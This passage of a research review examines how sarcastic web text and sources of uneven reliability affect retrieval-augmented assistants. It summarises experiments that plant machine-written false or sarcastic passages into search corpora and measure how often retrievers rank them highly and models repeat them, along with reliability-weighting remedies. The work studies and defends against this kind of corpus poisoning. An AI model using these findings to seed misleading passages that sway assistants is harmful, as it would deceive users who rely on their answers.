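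Take 10,000 passages, 1% of them sarcastic, and a detector with 90% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 90% specificity, the share of serious passages that it correctly leaves alone. It flags 90 of the 100 sarcastic passages and 990 of the 9,900 serious ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags, or 8%, are right, and it flags eleven serious passages for every sarcastic one. In general, if a share b of passages is sarcastic, the chance that a flag is right is

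sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The table applies this to the same detector at different rates. The last two rows use the invented joke rates from earlier for thinly covered and absurd questions.

| Share of passages that are sarcastic | Chance that a flagged passage is sarcastic | Chance that an unflagged passage is sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
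| 33% | 82% | 5% |
| 98% | 99.8% | 84% |

GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 78% on the author-labelled tweets. If 1% of texts were sarcastic, about 4% of its flags would be right. At the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its flags to be right.

The detector is much more useful on questions that few pages cover. Suppose again that one in three lone pages is a joke, that jokes are always false, and that serious pages are right 90% of the time. Without the detector, a lone page's claim has a 60% chance of being true. That chance rises to 85% if the detector doesn't flag the page and falls to 16% if it does. These figures assume that the detector works as well on such pages as on its test data, which is optimistic because detectors transfer badly to new data.

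The same sarcasm flag should therefore count more for some types of question than for others. A system would do better to use the flag and the joke rate for that type of question to decide how much to lower a claim's weight than to delete every flagged passage.

### What a correct label provides

Recognising that a remark is sarcastic is a different task from working out what its author means. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2021) uses one set of examples to test whether systems recognise ironic intent and another to test whether they can work out the intended meaning.

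Even the intended meaning of a sarcastic text may not answer the user's question. Oprea and Magdy collected literal versions of sarcastic tweets from the people who wrote them. One tweet joked that people had been faking the moon landings for years, and its literal version states that the landings happened, which would answer a question about them. Another called staring into the fridge without choosing anything a cool way to diet. Its literal version says that the writer often does this and walks away with nothing, which would not help someone looking for a diet.

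A system uses a sarcasm label mainly to avoid treating a passage as literal evidence. For the pizza question, it would remove the glue comment and keep the other replies, including the correct one about too much sauce. If a question is well covered, enough evidence can also remain after false alarms. For example, if 50 serious pages address it, a detector with 90% specificity would wrongly remove about five and leave about 45.

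When a query returns only one source, removing that page because it was flagged as sarcastic leaves the assistant with no evidence, so it must abstain or rely on what it learned in training. Removing the page prevents a false answer if the flag is correct, but discards the only good source if the flag is mistaken.

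## Experiments that put sarcastic passages into retrieval

An assistant could keep a passage that looks sarcastic, rather than delete it, and take the tone into account when it writes the answer. In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models do this, partly in response to the mistakes of Google's AI Overviews. Later versions of the paper are titled *Emotional RAG LLMs*.

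### Making Wikipedia sarcastic

The team started with Natural Questions, a public set of questions that people typed into Google, and 21 million Wikipedia passages to search for answers. For each test question, a retriever called GPL picked the 200 best-matching passages, which came to 971,384 different passages in all. Meta's Llama3-70B-Instruct then produced two sarcastic versions of them:

- For the true version, the model made the passage sarcastic but kept the correct answer if the passage contained it.
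- For the false version, the model first changed some of the facts without changing the tone. If the passage contained the correct answer, the model had to remove it. It then made the result sarcastic.

The false passages differ from ordinary sarcasm, which a reader can often reverse to find out what the author believes. Here the model had already swapped a true name or date for a false one, so a reader who recognises the sarcasm still doesn't learn the correct one.

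The team built three test sets from these passages and compared them with the original one. Each question came with ten passages.

| Test set | Sarcastic share of the passages | Sarcastic passages that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | – |
| All sarcastic | All | None |
| Hand-placed | About 40% | Half |
| Retrieved | Roughly 23% to 31% | All |

For the hand-placed set, the team put a false sarcastic passage next to each of the first two correct passages and replaced some of the incorrect ones with true sarcastic versions. For the retrieved set, the team added the false sarcastic passages to the corpus and searched again with GPL, which is closer to what happens on the web.

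### What the retrievers returned

The team also ran two other retrievers on the enlarged corpus. The table shows how often each one ranked a correct passage first, before and after the change, and how many of its results were sarcastic.

| Retriever | Correct passage first, before | Correct passage first, after | Sarcastic passage first | Sarcastic share of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 36.1% | 32.1% | 11.8% | 36.1% |
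| LLM-Embedder | 27.6% | 25.2% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| BGE-M3 | 34.9% | 29.2% | 16.2% | 23.4% |

Most of the sarcastic passages that ranked first displaced incorrect passages. With GPL, for example, sarcastic passages took 11.8% of first places, but the share held by correct passages fell by only 4 percentage points. The paper's text gives the loss as 3% to 6% across cut-offs, while its table shows losses of 1.3 to 6 points.

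Sarcastic passages made up 4.5% of the corpus, but their share of first-place results was 2.2 to 3.6 times that, and their share of the top 100 was 4 to 8 times that. Reichman and colleagues conclude that the retrievers over-represented them, but 4.5% is the wrong baseline because every sarcastic passage was a rewrite of one that GPL had already ranked in the top 200 for a test question. Most of the 21 million originals were unrelated to any of the questions.

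A better baseline is a retriever that ignores tone and altered facts. It would score each top passage and its sarcastic twin about equally, so around half of its results would be sarcastic. Sarcastic passages made up 12% of GPL's first-place results and 36% of its top 100, so GPL tended to rank the twins below the originals. The missing answers may explain some of that. The comparison is less exact for the other two retrievers, because the rewritten passages came from GPL's top results. The experiment shows that sarcastic text on the right topic often reaches the top results, but not that retrievers prefer sarcasm.

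The rewrites may also have had an advantage because a machine wrote them. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, gave retrievers human-written passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. Before training on MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, the retriever Contriever ranked the relevant human passage first for 23.5% of questions in Natural Questions and the machine version first for 19.6%. After training, the figures were 25.9% and 32.5%. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes such preferences to surface features that happen to predict relevance in the training data.

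Xion and Nejdl didn't test the retrievers from the sarcasm study. If those retrievers have the same bias, the sarcastic tone may have hurt retrieval of the rewrites more than the results show. Adding neutral machine-written paraphrases to the corpus would separate the effect of tone from the effect of machine writing.

### What the models answered

The team tested eleven models and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. The table shows results with a basic prompt for three of the models, along with the average for all eleven.

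| Model | Original | All sarcastic | Hand-placed | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.6% | 45.4% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama2-70B | 50.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 46.2% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 56.8% | 55.7% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| Average of 11 models | 44.9% | 45.1% | 39.7% | 41.2% |

Sarcastic passages with correct facts had little effect on average, so the models could usually find a fact in a sarcastic sentence. False sarcastic passages lowered every model's score, by 3.1 to 7.1 points on the hand-placed set. Larger models didn't consistently lose less. Qwen2-72B lost 5.1 points, while the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B lost 4.4.

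Reichman and colleagues conclude that models often fail to treat sarcasm as a sign that a passage may be inaccurate. To test that, they would need to compare false sarcastic passages with false neutral ones. If models did equally badly with both, the sarcasm didn't help them avoid the errors, and if they did worse with the sarcastic passages, the tone itself was harmful. The team created neutral false passages as an intermediate step, but didn't report any answers based on them.

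The scoring method also makes it hard to tell what went wrong. When asked who wrote the music for the new Blade Runner film, Llama2-7B listed the two correct composers along with Vangelis and the New American Orchestra. This counted as correct, so an answer that includes both the true claim and the false one can get full marks. But "Christopher Lloyd" counted as wrong because the reference answer was "Christopher Allen Lloyd". The scores also don't distinguish answers that repeat a planted falsehood from answers of "I don't know", although the difference matters a great deal to users.

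### The order of the passages

On the hand-placed set, the results depended on which passage came first. Llama2-7B scored 41.4% when the false sarcastic passages came before the correct ones and 45.5% when they came after, almost the same as the 45.6% it scored with no sarcastic passages. Reichman and colleagues suggest that the model pays close attention to the first of two similar passages and less to the second.

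The effect of order is probably smaller in practice. Even in the top 100 passages from GPL and the other retrievers, a correct passage's sarcastic version came before it only 1.3% to 1.9% of the time, so the hand-placed set tests a rare arrangement. The team also measured this effect on only one model.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, compared artificial arrangements of passages with ordinary search results. When they moved one relevant passage around among weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy varied between 79.0% and 82.7%. With real search results, it scored 68.5% in ranked order and 71.0% in random order, a difference that wasn't significant. They explain that relevant passages and highly misleading ones both tend to rank near the top, so positional bias favors both. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local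 Explanations* (2026) finds that models relied more on the first documents in ranked order, but about equally on all positions after shuffling.

### Asking the model to consider intent

The 2024 paper's remedy combines an "intent prompt", which tells the model to consider the connotations of what it reads, with a tag on each passage that labels it as sarcastic or not. In the main test, the tags were always right. In another, they came from a RoBERTa-based classifier that the team had trained on Reddit comments from SARC.

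The team tested the parts separately on Llama2-7B:

| Instructions | Original | All sarcastic | Hand-placed | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 45.6% | 45.4% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| Tags only | 45.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% | 43.2% |
| Intent prompt only | 49.2% | 48.1% | 45.8% | 45.1% |
| Both | 49.6% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.2% |

The intent prompt produced most of the improvement, and adding tags to it made almost no difference. Much of the prompt's benefit can't come from a better understanding of sarcasm, because it also raised the score by 3.6 points on the original passages, which contain no added sarcasm. The prompt may make the model read more carefully or write longer answers, which are more likely to contain the reference answer.

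Tags alone had a smaller but more specific effect. They made no difference on the original and all-sarcastic sets, where they shouldn't matter, and added 2.4 and 1.6 points on the two sets with false passages. This would be expected if the model gave slightly less weight to tagged passages. However, the result comes from only one model, and the effect disappeared when the intent prompt was also used.

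Across all eleven models, the prompt with perfect tags raised the average on the hand-placed set from 39.7% to 40.9%. It also raised the average on the original set, so the gap between the two sets narrowed by less than half a point. On the hand-placed set, Llama2-7B gained 4.1 points and Mistral 7B gained 2.5, while Qwen2-72B didn't change and Phi-3-Small lost 0.8.

The advantage also disappeared when the team asked for answers of one to three words. The average share of exact matches on the hand-placed set fell from 27.1% with the basic prompt to 26.4% with the intent prompt and perfect tags. Reichman and colleagues think the models had difficulty accounting for intent in short answers. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the intent prompt had helped by making answers longer.

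The paper's text reports an average gain of 2.8% for Llama2-70B, but its table supports this only for perfect tags. With the classifier's tags, the model scored 2.0 to 3.3 points below the basic prompt on all four sets. Tagging errors are unlikely to explain this, because the classifier labelled 98.1% of the original passages correctly. Llama2-7B, by contrast, scored higher on the hand-placed set with the classifier's tags (48.2%) than with perfect ones (45.5%). The two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, such as where the tag appeared. In a separate test, moving the tag from before the passage to after it raised Llama2-7B's score on the hand-placed set by 2.2 points.

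### How useful the tags would be on the web

The classifier was 96.9% accurate on the team's passages but only 66.9% accurate on SARC, the human-written data it had trained on. Reichman and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written sarcasm is probably too easy to detect, and describe some of it as over the top despite the instruction to be subtle. If the 66.9% accuracy applied equally to sarcastic and serious text, and 1% of web passages were sarcastic, only about 2% of the passages tagged as sarcastic would actually be sarcastic.

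Even a perfect sarcasm tag wouldn't show whether a passage's facts were right. The classifier recognised 96.3% of the sarcastic passages, whether their facts were true or false. The best response to a tag therefore depends on the test set. On the retrieved set, deleting every tagged passage would remove about 96% of the false passages and 2% of the ordinary ones. On the all-sarcastic set, the same rule would delete nearly all the evidence, although every passage was true. The paper's tables don't include results for deletion, which would have been a useful comparison for the prompt.

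### Rewriting passages in a neutral tone

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tried a third remedy in a companion paper, *Reading with Intent: Neutralizing Intent*. They removed the sarcasm before the model read the passage, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained to translate text from one tone to another. They first had five language models rewrite Wikipedia passages in 11 tones, including anger, envy and sarcasm. They then trained the translator on 10,000 sentences, each with ten parallel versions.

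The researchers used the translator to neutralise all ten passages, then gave them to four of the original models along with the intent prompt and the classifier's tags. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the same set-up without neutralisation.

| Model | All sarcastic | Hand-placed | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +3.8 | −3.1 | −1.6 |
| Llama2-70B | +5.9 | +4.5 | +3.9 |
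| Qwen2-7B | +1.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

On average, neutralising improved results by 2.8 points when the sarcastic passages were true and made almost no difference when some were false. The text reports a change of −0.35 points on the hand-placed set, but the figures in the table average +0.35.

Llama2-70B strongly influences these averages, and its starting scores are the unusually low ones it got with the classifier's tags. The other three models lost about one point on average on each set with false passages. The loss is small, and four models are too few to establish it, but a loss is what one would expect if neutralising removed a useful warning. Reichman and colleagues acknowledge that models occasionally use sarcasm as a cue to whether a passage is trustworthy and that neutralising removes this cue, but they conclude that removing it neither helped nor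 hurt.

This test also partly makes up for the comparison missing from the first paper, because it includes the same false claims in a neutral tone. Models did about as well with these as with the sarcastic versions, so most of the damage probably came from the false facts themselves, and the models made little use of the tone as a warning.

One of the paper's own examples shows that neutralising sarcasm can lose the writer's attitude. A Reddit user wrote, "how dare you lie about Glorious Best Buy, that computer is only $1999.99". The translator turned this into a flat statement that the price of the Glorious Best Buy computer is $1999.99. That is good enough for someone who wants to know the price, but it drops the commenter's apparent mockery of the shop and of the idea that this was cheap. "Glorious" now looks like part of a product name. When the translator converted the sentence back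 into sarcasm, it called the computer "a steal".

Rewriting a sarcastic passage in a neutral tone would make a false claim in it look more reliable. An assistant that neutralises passages could avoid this by keeping the original tone as a separate label, so that the model receives both the plain version and the information that the author was joking.

### Why this doesn't test a lone joke

None of these test sets reproduces the rocks query, where the only relevant page was a joke. Every question came with ten passages, and in the hand-placed set the false passages appeared alongside correct ones. In the retrieved set, GPL found a correct passage in the top five for 60% of questions and in the top 20 for 76%, so between 60% and 76% of questions had one among their ten. The remaining questions are closer to a data void, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

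The scoring wouldn't suit a single-source test either, because it would count abstaining as a wrong answer, and abstaining is usually the best response when the only passage is false. A fair test would remove all the correct passages, leave one sarcastic page, and count how often the model repeated the page's claim, rejected it or said there wasn't enough evidence. It would also need some lone sarcastic pages that are true, since a model could otherwise do well by rejecting everything with a mocking tone.

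The questions may also be too easy to represent obscure topics. Natural Questions includes many questions on popular subjects, such as who played Doc Brown in Back to the Future, and a model may have learned the answers in training. The tables have no scores for models answering without documents, so readers can't tell how often this training helped a model answer correctly despite a false passage.

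### Evidence from later models

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment on current ones. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 still sometimes abandons a correct answer for a false passage, which suggests that the underlying weakness remains, but they didn't test sarcastic passages.

The closest follow-up, *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026), uses human-written passages from old books on Project Gutenberg, sorted into nine tones with 1,600 questions for each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of questions correctly for neutral passages and 39% for sarcastic ones. Scores for the other seven tones ranged from 31% to 39%, so sarcasm wasn't unusually difficult.

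The nine-point gap may have little to do with tone. Each tone had its own passages and questions, and the neutral passages averaged 177 words, compared with 51 for the sarcastic ones. In a human check of the dataset, annotators' answers matched the expected answer for 47% of the neutral questions and 40% of the sarcastic ones, a gap nearly as large as the model's. The test also had no retrieval step and no planted falsehoods, so it measured only whether a model can find information in a sarcastic passage.

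Reichman and colleagues also trained models to keep the effects of tone separate from the rest of their processing, by penalising differences between their internal representations of the same passage in different tones. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Natural Questions, accuracy on the book passages was 37.7% with this method and 35.2% with ordinary training. Like neutralising, the method assumes that tone is a distraction from the facts. The researchers didn't test whether this training makes a model more likely to treat a joke as fact.

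## Experiments in which assistants weigh conflicting sources

The sarcasm experiments gave models no information about who had written each passage. Other researchers keep track of the source and test whether an assistant answers better when it gives reliable sources more weight. Some estimate reliability from agreement among sources, as truth discovery does, and others from media ratings or the type of website.

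### A weighted vote inside a retrieval system

An ordinary retrieval system pools all its documents and keeps those most similar to the query, so one bad source can fill the results with relevant but false pages. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a system called RA-RAG that keeps each source's documents apart. A source can be a news website, a politician or a single social media account. RA-RAG answers a question in four steps:

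1. It retrieves the three best-matching documents from one source. A language model answers from those documents alone, or replies "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant.
2. A separate program checks whether the documents support the answer. If they don't, the system changes the answer to "I don't know".
3. After repeating this for other sources, the system groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".
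4. It adds up the weights of the sources behind each group and returns the answer with the largest total.

The weights come from an earlier stage, before any user asks a question. The system generates test questions from the sources' own documents. For example, a page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?" Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the system holds a vote on each test question. It then sets each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out replies of "I don't know". With N sources, the new weight is

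v = Nw − 1

and the system repeats the votes until the weights settle. This is a simpler, straight-line version of the logarithmic weight used in truth discovery.

Step 2 includes the check because models often answer from memory. When the documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B still gave the correct answer 26% of the time and made something up 23% of the time. Without the check, those answers would count for or against the source. With the check, the share of "I don't know" replies rose from 51% to 91%.

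Consulting every source for every question would be slow, so RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable and stops when four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant.

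One test question was when the eighth season of the television series Shameless would start. Three of the six sources had no relevant documents. Two sources, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018, and one, with 0.89, gave the correct answer, November 2017. A majority vote picks 2018, but RA-RAG gives the two wrong sources a combined weight of 1.48 and the correct one a weight of 4.34.

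### Results with simulated sources

Hwang and colleagues built their sources from public question sets. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased passages that contained the right answer and wrote false passages to support wrong answers. In the hardest test, each of nine sources covered 60% of the questions. Reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, which got 25.3% right without any documents.

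| Unreliable sources (of nine) | Ordinary retrieval | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were nearly always wrong. Agreement between sources could identify the two reliable ones because those two usually gave the same answer. Each unreliable source picked its false answer at random from a list of nine, so two wrong sources agreed only one time in nine.

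RA-RAG has no step for detecting copies. If seven websites all copied the same false stories, it would probably rate them as the best sources because they would always agree with each other. The truth discovery methods made the same mistake on flight data.

Even with perfect weights, only 55.8% of answers in the last row were right, partly because the two reliable sources didn't cover every question. Each had nothing relevant on 40% of the questions, so on 16% neither could answer, and almost all the votes came from sources that were wrong nine times out of ten.

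### Two politicians and an account on X

Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimation stage on three real sources. Two were politicians whose claims had already been judged by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, which had covered 388 claims by one and 104 by the other. The third was an X account that shares breaking news, and the researchers checked 244 of its posts from January 2025 themselves. For each claim, the system retrieved 20 Google News results and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the claim was true.

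| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Accuracy on single claims | Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| X account | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The last column follows from the numbers of true and false claims. For the X account, the system did only about six percentage points better than it would have by calling every post true. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of other sources on very recent events.

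The estimate for the account is more accurate than the judgements of individual posts behind it, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If the system reached a verdict on every post, then by these figures it rejected about 35 true posts and accepted about 15 of the 64 false ones. Such an estimate could help decide how much weight to give the account in a vote, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to believe a single post that nobody else has confirmed.

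The researchers then resampled the X posts to create versions of the account that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. The correlation between estimated and actual reliability was 0.991. That high correlation doesn't show that the checker judged individual posts well, since any checker with steady error rates would produce nearly a straight line even if it misjudged many of them.

### RA-RAG on a single-source query

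The Shameless example also shows how a system can rely on unreliable sources when the reliable ones don't cover the question. Suppose the only source with the correct date had omitted it. The three most reliable remaining sources, rated 0.98, 0.93 and 0.80, contain nothing relevant, so the system skips them and uses the sources rated 0.32 and 0.26. Both give November 2018, and the system selects that date, with a total weight of 1.48, because there is no competing answer.

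The rocks query would go the same way. A medical site and a geological survey might top the list, but neither is likely to have a page on how many rocks to eat. The system would continue down the list until it reached the copy of the Onion article on ResFrac's website. The article recommends at least one small rock a day, so the answer would pass the check in step 2, which tests only whether the source supports the answer, not whether it is true. As this would be the only candidate, the system would return it even with a negative weight, because the algorithm picks the largest total without requiring a minimum.

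A minimum weight would be easy to add, but unopposed claims can inflate the weights, as in CATD, because a source that is alone on a test question always matches the winning answer. Suppose a website is right on 10 of the 20 test questions that other sources also answer, and is the only source on another 80. Its estimated reliability would be 90%, although it was right on only 50% of the questions where its answers could be compared with others. The system would then move it up the list and consult it earlier.

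Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to specialised topics, which have few references to check against, and suggest using expert knowledge instead. They also warn that a reliable account can suddenly start publishing falsehoods, for instance after someone hacks it, and that weights calculated in advance wouldn't reflect this until the next update.

### Letting a model judge credibility

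Two newer designs add a language model's assessment of the evidence, which could in principle help when there is nothing to compare. *MultiRAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts tables, structured files and text into simple facts like those in Knowledge-Based Trust. It groups the facts that answer the same query and measures how similar their values are. If a group is consistent, the system needs only one or two facts from it. If not, it keeps more and scores each fact on how well it agrees with the others, how authoritative a language model rates it, and how accurate its source has been on past queries.

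In one example, MultiRAG was asked whether flight CA981 from Beijing to New York was on time. It gave the airline's data a confidence of 0.89 and user forums 0.47, discarded the forums, and answered that a typhoon had delayed the flight until after 14:30. Favoring the airline's data is sensible for flight times, although a passenger posting from the departure gate might know about a delay before it appears in the airline's system.

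On 100 queries per dataset, MultiRAG had an F-score of 66.8% on book data, compared with 59.1% for the best rival, and 78.6% on stock data, compared with 68.4%. The paper's text says that MultiRAG beat every other method on all four datasets, but its table shows three rivals ahead on flight data, the best of them with 79.1% to MultiRAG's 74.9%.

A fact supplied by only one source can't be checked against other sources. MultiRAG puts such facts in a separate set of "isolated points" and passes them to the language model along with the rest. Their credibility then depends on the source's history and the model's assessment. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the model assesses isolated facts correctly, and they list reliance on a model's assessment as a possible security weakness.

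ReliableRAG, which Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, published in August 2026, doesn't use agreement or the source's identity at all. A language model rates every extracted fact from 0 to 10. It first considers whether the subject and object exist, then whether the claimed relationship between them is plausible. It should give a low score to the claim that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, because Einstein and the prize are real but the relationship is wrong. The system combines this score with the fact's relevance to the question:

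reliability score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

It then links the best facts into chains, since the test questions require several pieces of information. In the chain for a question whose answer is Donald Duck, one fact is that Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney to base the Oregon Duck mascot on the character, and the other is that the character dates from 1934.

For each question, Jiang and colleagues planted one false document written by another language model. The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the correct answer on three sets of questions.

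| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, nothing planted | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| ReliableRAG, perfect credibility scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, scores from a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| Deleting documents that a model scored low | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |

The researchers assigned the "perfect" scores themselves, giving 10 to genuine Wikipedia documents and 1 to planted ones. Those results show how well the system could perform if the false documents had already been identified. When a model assigned the scores instead, accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points. With the model's scores, deleting low-scoring documents worked almost as well on HotpotQA as the full method.

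ReliableRAG can score a claim that appears on only one page, which voting can't do. But the score comes from the model's existing knowledge, which tends to be thinnest on obscure subjects. The system also keeps the highest-scoring facts without requiring a minimum score, so it can keep a doubtful fact when few others score higher.

### Credibility ratings from outside

Credibility labels avoid the circularity of estimating sources' reliability from their agreement with each other. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the bias and factual accuracy of news publishers. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged and retrieved ten web pages for each. They kept the 611 claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages. One claim was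 that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. On this claim, the BBC contradicted Iran's Mehr News Agency, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as untrustworthy.

The system can use the ratings at three points. It can filter out pages from low-rated publishers, combine the rating with relevance when it ranks passages, or show the model a description of the publisher next to each passage. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which weight the classes of true and false claims equally.

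| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Filtering out low-rated publishers | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Combining ratings with relevance in the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describing the publisher next to each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| The same, with a model describing unrated publishers | 69.3 | 73.5 |

Describing the publisher worked best but added only two to three points. The paper's text gives a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1, but the table doesn't support that figure for any comparison with the plain prompt. Ranking by credibility made results worse, probably because a well-rated publisher may have little to say about the claim. Ge and colleagues add that reducing a description to a single number loses information, and that filtering can remove the misleading page a model needs to identify what is in dispute.

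The accuracy figures are less useful, because the correct answer was "No" for 486 of the 611 questions. A program that always said "No" would score 79.5%, and the best result on these questions was 80.7%. A majority vote among passages also reached about 80%, mostly by answering "No". Its macro-F1 score was 46, barely above the 44 that constant "No" answers would get.

People had trouble with these claims too. The project's annotators rated as trustworthy 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Four language researchers judged a sample of 20 claims with 49% accuracy without ratings and 50% with them. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to think that a rating alone settles a dispute.

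Developers can also train a model to use credibility labels. In credibility-aware generation, which Pan, Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the training examples label each document's credibility so that the model learns to rely on the more credible ones. Hwang and colleagues object that the method doesn't suit sources with obscure reputations, and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee reliability. When Jiang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, it gave the exact answer to only 5.8% of HotpotQA questions, even with perfect labels. They attribute this to the model writing long explanations instead of short answers. On a more lenient measure based on overlapping words, it scored 21.5% with perfect labels and 17.9% with labels from a model.

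### Scoring websites by type

A cheaper kind of label gives one score to every website of the same type. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by such a score:

| Type of source | Score |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
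| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

They chose these numbers by judgement and tested them on 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The average number of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and the number rose for two of the ten queries.

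Relevance improved much more than safety, which is odd because the researchers defined relevance by topic, not by source. The most likely explanation is that most of the documents they had marked as relevant came from high-scoring types. They describe the results as exploratory because they used ten queries and ran no significance test. The method also relied on accurate labels for every document. When the researchers gave misleading documents the label of a better type, the system had more trouble excluding them.

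This score can affect a query that only one source answers, unlike a weight in a vote. Suppose a forum post is the only page that answers a question and has a similarity of 0.9. Its adjusted score is 0.36. A government page on a related subject needs a similarity of just over 0.4 to rank above it. If five such pages do, the forum post drops out of the top five, whether it is a joke or the only correct answer. The model then has to answer from pages that don't address the question, though it might detect that they don't.

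### Unrated sites and individual accounts

Ratings are least available for the sources that matter most in a data void. Media Bias/Fact Check covers news publishers, so it has little reason to assess a geological software company or a small hobby site. Ge and colleagues marked the background of unrated publishers as missing. They also tried having a language model search for information about these publishers and write a description, but they found no clear overall benefit, and a search can reveal little about a website that nobody has written about.

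Developers have to choose a default reliability score for unrated sites. A neutral default gives a new hoax site the same starting score as an honest local newspaper. A low default, like the 0.35 that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave to unknown sources, penalises both. The right value depends on why a site is unrated, which the label doesn't show.

A rating normally applies to a whole website, which causes a different problem on forums. The glue comment and "Too much sauce, bro" are both user-generated text on Reddit, so both would get 0.40. Multiplying both similarities by 0.40 doesn't change their order, so the glue comment would still rank higher if it matched the query better. Satire can also be republished on a site with a better label. The rocks article would deserve a very low score on The Onion's website, but ResFrac's copy could be mistaken for an organisation's report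 and get 0.70.

Scoring each account separately would help only with the few accounts that have long records. Ge and colleagues left out claims from social media because search engines are less likely to find them, so their experiment provides little evidence about pseudonymous authors.

### What models find convincing without help

Most assistants have to handle conflicting pages without explicit weights, so it matters what sways a model by default. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a disputed question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and two web passages supporting opposite answers. They counted how often the models sided with each passage, then edited the passages to see which changes affected the result.

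The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, mainly favoured passages that were relevant to the question. They chose a passage considerably more often when it had an added opening sentence saying which question it was about. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or made them choose it less often. A preference for relevance favours on-topic jokes, such as the glue comment, as much as serious advice. However, the experiment left out web addresses and publication dates, so it tested how the models responded to the text and not to its source.

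In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented people, buildings and events, and gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. Neither version was more plausible, so the models could only use the named source to choose between them. The sources, also invented, included government agencies, newspapers, ordinary people and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505, which imitate the usernames that Reddit suggests.

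The researchers measured how much adding source names changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A username made from an ordinary first and last name had no consistent effect. Models can thus partly distinguish which sources tend to be reliable, even without a rating system, but not which of two unfamiliar accounts is more reliable.

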